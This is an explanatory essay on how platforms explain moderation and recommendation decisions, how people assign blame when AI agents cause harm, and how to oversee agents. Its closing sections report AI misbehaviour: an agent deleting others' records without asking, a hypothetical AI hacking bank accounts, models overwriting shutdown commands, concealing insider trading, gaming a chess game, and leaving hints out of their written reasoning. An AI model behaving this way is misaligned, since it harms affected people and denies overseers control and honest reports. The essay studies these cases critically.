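Later behaviour reveals little about beliefs. A user might stop breaking a rule because she now understands it, or because she thinks the moderators are targeting her and has become careful. To find out which, researchers have to ask users. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, 2019). Of the respondents, 37% hadn't understood why their post was removed and 29% felt some frustration. Those who had received an explanation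 were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. The survey can't establish that the explanations caused this difference, but the pattern fits the results on behaviour.

A label can be too vague to explain a decision. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion of the Reddit research among users of the forum software Discourse, one participant imagined how someone would respond if their post were flagged as "inappropriate": "Whaddya mean, inappropriate?! This post is totally fine!" The post's author could already guess that somebody disapproved, but can't learn why from the label.

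### Notices from people and from bots

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different moderators, using 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They sorted the moderators by username into bots, personal accounts and accounts shared by a moderation team. For each user, they estimated the probability of self-censorship (an unusually steep drop in posting) and of compliance (continuing to post without repeatedly breaking rules).

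| Bots compared with | Self-censorship | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | 7.2 percentage points lower | 4.5 points higher |
| Team accounts | 8.5 points lower | 7.8 points higher |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally because they see it as applying a rule. A team account is not clearly a person or a machine, so users may feel they have nobody to appeal to. The explanation about bots would fit the hiring experiments, in which people saw less prejudice in an algorithm than in a human. But Zhou and colleagues observed only what users did, and did not ask whether they thought the moderator was biased.

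Bots and human moderators also handled different problems. About 55% of the bots' explanations concerned the user's account, for example because it was too new, compared with about 15% of those from personal accounts. An account stops being too new with time, whether or not the user learns anything. This can't fully account for the difference between bots and humans, which appeared in every category of violation and was largest for harmful or illegal content. But within a category, moderators may handle the more serious cases or more difficult users themselves.

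The evidence on trust comes from experiments that Zhou and colleagues review. In one, by Molina and Sundar, people's trust depended on which mental shortcuts the apparent source of the decision triggered. Calling a moderator "automated" may therefore reassure someone who thinks software is impartial and annoy someone who thinks it is clumsy. In another, by Gonçalves and colleagues, sending users to general community guidelines made a deletion seem less fair, while a transparent explanation increased trust.

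Longer explanations aren't always better. On Reddit, longer removal messages were associated with more rule-breaking afterwards, especially when the removed posts were harmful or illegal. Perhaps an elaborate justification made the removal feel more serious. Moderators may also have written longer messages to users they expected to cause trouble.

If people do take a bot's decision less personally, an operator could prevent some false accusations by truthfully saying that software removed a post. But the notice could also discourage users from challenging a bad decision.

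### Reasons that satisfy without informing

Some explanations are so general that they would fit almost any decision. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts to collect the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos. TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. Such a reason could be true of thousands of videos the user never sees, so it hardly explains why she saw this one.

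The researchers controlled the accounts, so they could also check the reasons that cited a user's own behaviour. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. A real user who noticed this might suspect TikTok of inventing reasons to hide something, when the cause might be a bug. If she didn't notice, she might believe her own behaviour had produced the recommendation and never ask about the company's choices.

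Researchers have tested Facebook's advertising explanations in a similar way. They bought advertisements and compared the targeting they had chosen with what Facebook told the people who saw the ads. According to Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

Most users can't make such comparisons, but may be satisfied with an explanation anyway. In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to evaluate "Why am I seeing this?" explanations from four platforms. Participants found them generally satisfactory, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclosed how their algorithms work. People who already understood algorithms better rated the explanations higher, and their understanding mattered more to the ratings than the platform or the style of explanation.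 The explanations may therefore be least useful to people who know little about algorithms.

Another reason satisfaction is a poor measure of an explanation is that people may not read it. Users of a news service said they wanted to know why it had recommended an article, but adding reasons didn't change how often they opened articles. The researchers thought most users had probably paid no attention to the reasons. An operator could truthfully report that it offers explanations and that few people complain about them, even if hardly anyone has learned anything from them.

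### How explanations can shift blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations, which a system gives after it has made a decision, can also lead people to blame the wrong party. When people blame someone, they consider the reasons that person acted on. Software that gives reasons can seem to have acted on them, so people may think it meant to do what it did. Even if they see no intention, they may blame the system because they think something so articulate could have decided better.

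Counterfactual explanations can shift blame to the person the decision harmed. Telling someone that she would have got a loan with more collateral makes the refusal look like something she controlled, even if she has no way to get more. A creator who learns that her photograph needed more replies may blame her caption. In both cases, she is less likely to think about the people who chose the criteria. Lima and colleagues point out that designers also choose the explanations, so a company could use them to shift blame deliberately, a form of agency laundering.

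Lima and colleagues answer several objections. One is that courts could hold companies liable regardless of whom the public blames. They reply that the public may resist laws that clash with its view of who is to blame, and that public opinion affects which laws get passed. Another is that designers could accept responsibility for what their systems do. They agree that designers should, but doubt that enough of them will.

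The objection that nobody has measured the effect is harder to answer. The paper draws on research into how people blame AI, but doesn't report an experiment comparing blame with and without an explanation. Existing results suggest the effect could be small in some cases. Bigman and colleagues found that describing an algorithm as humanlike made it seem more prejudiced without increasing outrage, and Hou and colleagues found that humanlike wording hardly changed whom people held responsible. But neither study tested software that gives reasons for its decisions.

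The effect probably also depends on what the explanation includes. Compare two truthful notices about the same photograph:

- "Our system gave your photograph a nudity score of 0.83 and removed it."
- "Our policy team chose to remove photographs that score above 0.80, knowing that this would include some innocent ones. Yours scored 0.83."

The second notice identifies a decision people made and a drawback they accepted, so it gives the user someone to question besides the software. Lima and colleagues still want companies to explain decisions. They recommend using models designed to be understandable where possible, and keeping records of who commissioned, built, tested and deployed a system. They also advise against explanations that make the algorithm seem to be in charge.

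### Statements of reasons in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict a post for breaking the law or the platform's rules. Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a blogger's analysis of the law and of X's code, notes that these restrictions include demotion and shadowbanning. If a platform used automated means, it must say so, but it doesn't have to explain how they work.

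These statements mainly explain which rule a user broke. They don't have to include what would have changed the result or why the company adopted the rule. A user whose post did badly because the ranker predicted few replies has no right to a statement, since the platform didn't restrict her for breaking a rule. If the woman with eleven views lived in the EU and got no statement, the platform might not have restricted her photograph, or it might have broken the law by not sending one.

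Platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database shows what kind of restriction a platform reports, the grounds it gives and whether it used automation. Researchers can use it to count decisions and compare platforms. They can't see the posts, so they can't check whether a classifier mislabelled a holiday photograph as pornography. The platforms also supply the records, and have no reason to disclose an improper motive.

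### Tools for checking a restriction

Since 2023, Instagram's Account Status page has let creators check whether the platform considers their posts unsuitable to recommend to non-followers. Carolina Are surveyed 100 creators who post about pole dancing. According to LSE's *Instagram’s Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026), 65% said that the notifications hadn't improved their experience, and 72% said the same of being able to appeal. Some said Instagram kept flagging content that they had already appealed about, without telling them whether it had resolved the appeal.

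One creator called the page "an appeasement strategy", so at least some users took the explanation as a sign of the company's motives. Are agrees and calls the page "performative transparency". Pole dancers had good reason to be sceptical, because Instagram had apologised in 2019 for hiding their hashtags, which it said was a mistake. They are also far from typical users, and the survey didn't compare them with similar creators who had no access to the page. The survey shows that the tool failed to satisfy many of the people it should have helped most, but not how it affected users in general.

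X took longer to build a similar tool. Elon Musk announced in late 2022 that the company was working on one, and a designer showed mock-ups the following September but gave no launch date (Morris, 2023, *Twitter/X previews what 'shadowbans' will look like*). In August 2026, X began testing "Under the hood", which shows users labels that might limit the visibility of their accounts and posts. At the same time, it published code that affects visibility. Social Media Today reports that X's head of product suggested users give a chatbot the code and their account data to find out what was affecting their posts.

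To use the tool, an account must be at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the previous month, according to Roboin Blog (2026), and X is testing it with only some eligible accounts. X avoids the word "shadowban", which many people use more broadly than the company does. A user who finds no labels could therefore conclude that X hasn't shadowbanned her, even if she has lost most of her audience to ordinary ranking.

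The tool may also miss some deliberate demotions. Onyx Digital found that X's code for detecting spam replies exempts government accounts and some other high-reputation accounts from a label, but can still give their replies a ranking score of zero. If the tool shows only labels, these users wouldn't see the demotion. The author hadn't seen the tool's output and couldn't tell how often this happens. X also withheld the instructions for its spam-detecting AI model, saying that publishing them would help people game the system. That reason is plausible, but without the instructions outsiders can't check everything that might affect a reply.

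In September, X expanded the tool to show restrictions it had imposed to comply with local laws, including posts withheld after a legal demand and the country concerned. This could correct a belief about motive better than most labels, because a user who had blamed Musk would learn that a government had made the demand. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach*, quotes X as saying it made the change after seeing people's "appreciation" of more transparency about such restrictions.

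X hasn't published any evidence that users have become less suspicious. Even before the August release, some people took its disclosures as an admission that it suppresses accounts. IBTimes UK's *X Algorithm Update Tracks Suppressed Topics, Changing Posting Behaviour* quotes a TikTok user who told followers that X now shows "how censored or suppressed your account is". One post can't show what most users think, but X could survey them. It chose the test group at random from eligible accounts, so it could ask people with and without the tool whether they think X restricts them and why. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether the tool had made people less suspicious, and checking the answers against the labels would show whether their suspicions had become more accurate.

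### Why a true explanation may fail

An explanation has little effect on a suspicious user if a guilty company would have given the same one. Suppose the woman with eleven views thinks there is a 50% chance that someone ordered a restriction on her account. She estimates that an innocent company would blame its classifier 95% of the time, and a guilty one 90%. When the company blames its classifier, the probability of an order falls only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or 49%, so it is reasonable for her to remain almost as suspicious as before.

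Now suppose an independent auditor reads the company's logs and finds no order. If an auditor would report this in 95% of innocent cases but only 30% of guilty ones, the probability of guilt drops to about 23%. The audit is more persuasive because a guilty company is less likely to pass it. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes a similar comparison with cars, whose buyers can consult standard safety tests instead of relying on the manufacturer.

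Some users already believe that the system conceals things from them. Ridley (2023), in *Using folk theories of recommender systems to inform human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI)*, interviewed 19 Spotify users and named one of their folk theories "Withholds & Conceals". One participant thought that, when in doubt, Spotify recommends "the thing they're being paid to promote". If Spotify told that person that a song matched their listening history, they could believe it and still think somebody had paid for the recommendation.

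True explanations also go out of date. When X lowered the weight of a reply, advice based on the old weight became wrong. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, found that marking TikTok videos "Not Interested" reduced unwanted content, but that many accounts' feeds filled up with it again once they stopped marking it. A user who had learned that the button works might take this as proof that TikTok was ignoring her. Outside audits go out of date too. Researchers who tried to repeat earlier audits of TikTok found that the results often held only for a short time.

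Even an honest correction can look like a change of story, as with Meta's two accounts of the No Kings suspension. If companies dated each explanation and kept the old versions, outsiders could at least check whether the system had changed or only the company's account of it.

An explanation of why a post was removed can be completely true and still leave out the motive behind the rule. Suppose a platform wants to please a government, so it bans "distressing footage of arrests". It applies the ban to everyone and sends an accurate notice to each user whose post it removes. Testing the same post under another user's name would show no difference, because the bias is in the choice of rule. To discover the motive, someone would need the emails and meeting notes from when the platform adopted the rule.

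A fuller explanation would sometimes confirm the user's suspicion. If TikTok had told users about its old rule against "ugly facial looks", some would have been right to become more suspicious.

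## Who gets blamed when an AI agent causes harm

Feeds and moderation systems each do one kind of job, and people largely decide in advance how they do it. An AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal, so it may cause harm in a way that neither its user nor its operator had considered. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that users give agents both a task and considerable authority over how to do it.

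Suppose a restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password to his server and asks it to fix his slow website. The agent finds that the server is full. Delivery complaints have to be resolved within two days, so it assumes that order records more than a week old are useless and deletes them without asking. Most of the records belong to a neighbour, who runs an online electronics shop from the same server and loses $100,000.

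Nguyen and colleagues gave this story to some of their mock jurors. Nobody in the story wanted the neighbour's records deleted, but several people could have prevented it. The restaurant owner didn't tell the agent that the server held someone else's data, the neighbour had ignored two emails recommending backups, and the company behind the agent could easily have made it ask before deleting files. All three fall on the unintentional branch of the Path Model of Blame.

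But the agent's own behaviour looks intentional. Dennett's intentional stance describes it well, in that the agent "wanted" a faster website and "believed" that old orders didn't matter. People may therefore blame the agent itself, and it isn't clear whether that blame adds to the blame they give the humans or replaces some of it.

### When the agent chooses the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with British and American participants. In their story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI analyses various options and hacks into hundreds of bank accounts, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. The scenario is fairly plausible, since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' systems in 2026, as Nguyen and colleagues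 note.

In the first study, 50 people rated the AI and Brown separately on scales from 0 to 100, so the two scores didn't have to add up to 100. On average, they gave the AI 78 for blame and Brown 45. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the harm (68 versus 38). About a quarter of their written explanations mentioned intent or foresight, and a fifth mentioned autonomy.

The second study, with about 160 people, varied who decided what:

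| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets the goal and the means | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user sets the goal, the AI chooses the means | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI sets both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Brown's drop in blame from 87 to 50 is hard to interpret, because almost anyone would blame a man less for wanting money than for ordering a bank robbery. The AI's scores are more informative because it broke into the same bank in every version. Its blame rose by 26 points when hacking was its own idea.

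Letting the AI set the goal as well made no further difference. In that version, Brown only tells the AI that he has promising political projects and wants to raise money for a campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and targets the bank. Participants still gave Brown 49 points, although he hadn't asked it to do anything. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people may assume humans keep ultimate control over AI, but they didn't measure this.

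In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who read about misbehaving AI systems often blamed the user as well as the system. They thought users should understand what a system can and can't do, and many asked why the user hadn't shut it down and tried another. Participants who knew more about AI frequently blamed poor prompting. These criticisms could apply to Brown's vague request for money, but hardly to a conversation about his political plans.

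### The same act by a person

The third study swapped the roles. An AI tells Brown either to hack the bank or simply to make money quickly, and Brown does the hacking himself. Together with the second study, this shows how people judge a human and an AI for doing the same thing:

| What the human or AI did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 86.7 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank on orders | 87.1 | 47.4 |
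| Asked only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose to hack the bank and did it | 93.9 | 73.7 |

People blamed the human more in every row, which fits the algorithmic outrage deficit. The gap is widest for following orders. Brown received nearly as much blame for obeying an AI as for thinking of the crime himself, while the AI received far less when it obeyed him. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to perceived autonomy, since a person can refuse an order but participants may have thought of the AI as a tool under human direction. That view may become less common as people meet AI systems that refuse criminal requests.

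The comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and participants in the role-swap study were about seven years older on average. Age or some other difference could account for part of the gap, though probably not for 40 points.

### Adding the developer

Participants in the first three studies read nothing about the company that built the AI, but the 159 participants in the fourth did. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the company had discovered in security tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to outpace competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hacking, the company had failed to test it properly.

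| | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, no developer mentioned | 86.7 | 47.4 | – |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored its tests | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| AI chooses the hacking, no developer mentioned | 49.7 | 73.7 | – |
| AI chooses the hacking, developer skimped on tests | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

Including a developer in the scenario reduced the blame on Brown, but only when the AI had chosen the means. That 13-point drop was barely statistically significant, and it again depends on comparing separately recruited groups. However, the new version also gave participants another reason to blame Brown, because he left the AI running while he went grocery shopping even though the developer expected users to supervise it continuously. The developer's presence alone may therefore have reduced the blame on Brown by more than 13 points.

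Blame for the AI hardly changed in either case. People seem to have treated the AI's fault as separate from its maker's. If they had been blaming the AI as a stand-in for its maker, mentioning the maker should have lowered the AI's score.

Participants also blamed the developer about equally for ignoring a danger and for failing to look for it. They recognised that the developer that had run the tests was better able to foresee the harm (81 against 62), but they didn't blame it more. Brown's guilt also differs between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing. Still, the result gives companies little reason to expect to avoid blame by not testing.

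The fifth study divided the AI into a language model, which interprets the request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. When the AI chose the means, participants gave the tool 79 points of blame, the language model 70 and Brown 28. The two parts averaged about the same blame as the undivided AI had, but Brown received 21 points less than when the story described a single system.

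Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over more parties. In real disputes, a technical account of how an agent works may make its user look less responsible without drawing attention to its maker. When Brown had ordered the hacking, dividing the AI made no real difference, and participants gave him 93 points.

### When jurors can't blame the AI

An AI can't legally bear fault, so any blame people would have given it has to go to someone else. To find out who, Nguyen and colleagues asked each of their mock jurors to judge two stories. Jurors first divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the user, the AI system, and the deployer, which in these stories was the company that had both developed the system and put it into service.

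The researchers first taught jurors to count an action as fault only if it showed a lack of care, the harm would have been unlikely without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. Even so, 69 (36%) of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both stories gave the AI some fault in at least one.

In the story about the deleted records, about 37% of verdicts gave the agent some fault. The rate was about 40% for a story in which a chatbot repeated passages from an unpublished novel to strangers. That chatbot hadn't chosen a means to any goal, so people don't need to see an AI plan independently before they blame it. In the two stories where the deployer had not contributed to the harm, the rates were 16% and 10%.

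Jurors who blamed the AI agent disagreed about its relationship to its company. One gave the agent 65% of the fault for deleting records "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35%, but reasoned that the agent could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

The researchers then told all the jurors to leave the AI out, because it is not a legal person, and to divide the 100 points among the other three. Blame leakage occurs when blame first given to the AI moves to its user or the victim instead of its deployer. Nguyen and colleagues measure it in two ways. Here, *a* is the AI's original share, V₁, D₁ and U₁ are the shares of the victim, deployer and user in the first verdict, and V₂, D₂ and U₂ are their shares in the second.

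Absolute leakage assumes that the deployer should take on all of the AI's fault, and counts whatever the victim and user gain:

L(absolute) = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = a − (D₂ − D₁)

Proportional leakage allows for jurors who simply scale up the remaining shares until they total 100 again. It counts only what the victim and user receive beyond that:

L(proportional) = [V₂ − 100V₁/(100 − a)] + [U₂ − 100U₁/(100 − a)]

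Three jurors gave identical first verdicts on the leaked novel: 10% to the novelist, 40% to the deployer, 35% to an editor who had uploaded the manuscript, and 15% to the AI. Their second verdicts were very different:

| What the juror did | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −8 |
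| Scaled everyone up | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| Moved blame to the victim and user | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17 |

In the bottom row, the novelist gained 15 points and the editor 10, so absolute leakage is 25. Scaling up alone would have given the novelist 10/0.85 = 11.8 and the editor 35/0.85 = 41.2. The novelist ended up 13.2 points above these figures and the editor 3.8, so proportional leakage is about 17. In a case over a lost $100,000 book deal, this juror's change of mind could cost the novelist another $15,000.

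The juror moved more blame than the 15 points first assigned to the AI, because the deployer also lost 10. Some of the shift must therefore reflect a new opinion of the deployer. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of excluding the AI, since every juror received the same message. A comparison group that judged the stories twice without the message would have shown how much verdicts change anyway.

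Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage. The leakage went only to the user in 31 verdicts, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. Proportional leakage appeared in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), excluding two that had given the AI all of the fault. Both percentages are of verdicts, not jurors, and very small changes are not counted as leakage.

Which figure to use depends on what the AI's fault was in the first place. Someone who thinks a company should answer for everything its software does will prefer 73%. One juror took this view, writing that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". But a juror with no opinion on the question might also scale up, so the 27% is better evidence that people actively shift blame towards users and victims.

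Jurors who saw more of a mind in AI assigned it hardly any more of the fault. The AI's share of fault had a correlation of 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, neither clearly different from zero. The study is large enough to rule out a strong link between these measures. But the measures of perceived mind were fairly crude, because jurors rated the AI systems they use every day instead of the ones in the stories, and two-thirds gave the lowest possible score on both questions about feeling.

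### Sharing a job with an AI

When a person and an AI make a decision together at work, it may be impossible to tell which of them caused a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this problem with 1,801 participants. In the scenario, a bank employee processes loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system, and an audit finds that the team has done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants divided responsibility between the two team members on a sliding scale.

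| Mistake, and whose part the participant took | Employee's share with an AI | Employee's share with a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified finances, observer | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers, observer | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans customers couldn't repay, own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination, observer | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discrimination, own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Working with an AI raised the employee's share of the responsibility by 7 to 14 points. People assigned themselves a larger share too, even though they could easily have blamed the machine. Nyilasy and colleagues consider this surprising because the scenario gave no reason to hold either team member more responsible, and they argue that an even split would have been rational. That seems too strict, because participants may reasonably have assumed that a bank employee could overrule an AI, in which case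 the employee would deserve more than half.

In the second experiment, participants saw the employee as having more freedom to act than the AI, and this difference accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points. Mind perception didn't explain the effect, even though participants saw much less mind in the AI than in a colleague. Both findings rest on mediation analyses, so cause and effect remain uncertain. The researchers also didn't register their predictions in advance, and they tested only one kind of workplace.

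### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when something goes wrong with an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators had to infer how much water there was from a different tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident but had kept the reactor running.

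Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model of plane.

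The rules for certifying autopilots made it easier to blame the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then fails, the failure is considered the pilot's. A company that tells users to supervise its agent at all times creates a similar arrangement, because any harm the agent causes can be blamed on the user for not watching.

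Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but didn't rule out charges against the safety driver, whom television viewers had seen looking down before the crash. Investigators later reported that the software failed to recognise the pedestrian and that someone had disabled an automatic braking system. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) says that the driver, not the company, was eventually held criminally liable. It lists several failures besides the driver's inattention, including unrealistic expectations of how fast a human could react and a set-up that let the driver watch a video.

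*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous medicine. People blame the nurse whose job is now to check its advice.

But operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and news reports blamed the computer. Elish offers several reasons. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Apart from patients' reports of pain, the technicians had no sign that anything was wrong. The machine had also plainly failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the autopilot on Flight 447 had behaved as designed.

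These cases show that a moral crumple zone can form, but not how often it does. Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea, and she acknowledges that the operators made mistakes. Showing that they were blamed too much would require establishing how much blame they deserved, which is a moral question as well as a technical one.

### Reconciling the results

Carro and Lagnado found that people blame an AI more than its user, while Nyilasy and colleagues found that working with an AI makes people hold the human more responsible. These findings are compatible. In the role-swap study, an AI always received less blame than a person who did the same thing, so an employee's AI partner will take less of the blame than a human colleague would. The AI can still receive more blame than its user when itChose to commit a crime and the user didn't.

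The stories also differ in how much detail they give. Participants in the hacking studies read that the AI had chosen the crime autonomously. Those in the bank studies learned only that a team had made a mistake, and they seem to have assumed that the human had more freedom to decide. A real incident with an agent may look more like the bank case at first, since outsiders won't know which steps the user asked for.

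Blame also depends on who else is involved. Participants gave the developer 82 points and Brown 36, even though Brown was out shopping while he was supposed to be supervising the AI. He resembles the Uber safety driver, so we might expect him to become a moral crumple zone, but participants already knew that the developer had failed to test its product, as the public did with the Therac-25. In the first days after the Uber crash, people had footage of a distracted driver and little information about the software.

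Such information doesn't always protect users and victims from blame, though. Nguyen and colleagues told jurors in detail what each party, including the deployer, could have done, but some jurors still moved blame away from the company once they couldn't blame the AI. The developer study suggests a reason, which is that if people see the AI's fault as separate from its maker's, they may not think the maker should take the blame for it.

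Perceived autonomy does not explain other results. The AI that set its own goal received no more blame than the one that chose only the means. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model and a tool that the model directed to hack the bank, people blamed the tool more than the model. The researchers attribute this to the tool being closer to the harm. In the bank studies, autonomy accounted for less than half of the effect.

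Researchers also disagree about whether seeing a mind in an AI changes who gets blamed. A 2024 study by Minjoo Joo, cited by Carro and Lagnado, found that it leads people to blame the AI more and the human less. The mock jurors and the bank participants showed little sign of this. Research on cars is also divided. According to Nguyen and colleagues, one study found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made errors, people blamed the automated system less. Another found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation it tested.

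Findings differ most on how readily people blame an AI at all. An average of 74 points out of 100 suggests that most people do, but nearly two-thirds of the mock jurors gave the AI no points in either story. The jurors had learned strict tests for fault, were judging accidents rather than a bank robbery, and could give the AI points only by taking them from someone else. Any of these differences could have lowered the number who blamed it. People who react to news about an agent will not have had the jurors' training, so the jurors' answers may be a poor guide to public anger. It may also be hard to predict verdicts from the hacking studies.

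## How to oversee AI agents whose motives are easily misread

The agent that deleted the neighbour's order records to speed up a restaurant's website was pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. Anyone who had earlier described it as wanting to free up space could have predicted that it might delete something and removed its permission to delete files.

But the same description makes it easy to assume more. Destroying a stranger's property to get something done doesn't show that an agent is callous or will lie, though we would infer both about a person. We would also look for remorse in a person, but an agent's apology is weak evidence of what it will do next, because apologising doesn't retrain the model, and its next session may start with no record of the event. The restaurant owner would learn more by giving the agent a copy of another full server and seeing what it deleted.

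### The dispute over "scheming"

AI safety researchers use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, which are goals that people didn't intend or want the system to have. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warn that much of the evidence for scheming is weaker than the word suggests. They compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language.

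The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and seemed to have invented a phrase. Nobody had worked out how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been cueing the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in AI research. In a well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit and claimed to be blind to get the worker to solve a test meant to keep bots out. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, models playing chess against a strong program "hacked" the game. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study's definition of hacking also covered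 unexpected moves, which may have been bad chess.

They also argue that a menacing story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. When researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down, it sometimes keeps going. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anybody. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a survival instinct, but an agent that wavers over a shutdown command is still a problem for whoever has to switch it off. In one report, models sometimes overwrote the command even when researchers had explicitly told them not to.

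They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. A model can likewise take on many roles, so its conduct in one invented scenario may not predict its conduct elsewhere. This is a fair point about the model's character, if it has one, but an agent with access to a bank account can spend real money even when it is playing a role.

The argument for taking talk of agents' goals at face value comes largely from Dennett, who held that such talk is justified when it reliably predicts behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that agents already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody gave them. For example, an agent working on a coding problem may decide to download a software library. Describing this without mentioning goals would be long-winded, and would make it harder to foresee that the same agent might look for a way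 round a blocked download. Summerfield and colleagues also do not think scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They want stronger evidence because they take the risk seriously.

AI companies use motive language too. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where "the model pursues its own motivation" against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. That is a strong claim about a mind, but the blog's case studies involve acts that an evaluator can count, such as altering records or mislabelling a transcript. Two people who disagree about whether the model had a motive could still agree on how many records it altered.

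Research tends to lose its qualifications when it reaches the public. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* covers a study of one experimental Anthropic model, but its headline says "AI" was "hiding dangerous intent 70% of the time". Readers could easily think this describes the chatbot on their phone.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and people may too readily read this text as a record of the models' motives. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model managing an imaginary share portfolio received an insider tip and later had to report to its manager. Its reasoning sometimes included the words "I can't admit to acting on insider information".

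That is decent evidence that the misleading report wasn't accidental, because the text includes the fact the report left out. It is weaker evidence of a general tendency to deceive, because the researchers had supplied the tip and put the model under pressure to make money. An overseer would want to know how often the model lies without a tip or that pressure.

Omissions from a model's written reasoning are harder to interpret. Researchers gave models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned the hints in their written reasoning in only 20–30% of those cases.

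Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent took a forbidden shortcut. If it did, its reasoning would mention the shortcut a quarter of the time, and if it didn't, its reasoning would never mention one. The overseer reads the reasoning and finds nothing. The probability of a shortcut falls only to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43, or 43%

so the innocent-looking text has barely changed anything. The true rate for agents that work for hours could be quite different from the rate for exam questions, but nobody should treat silence as clearance without measuring it.

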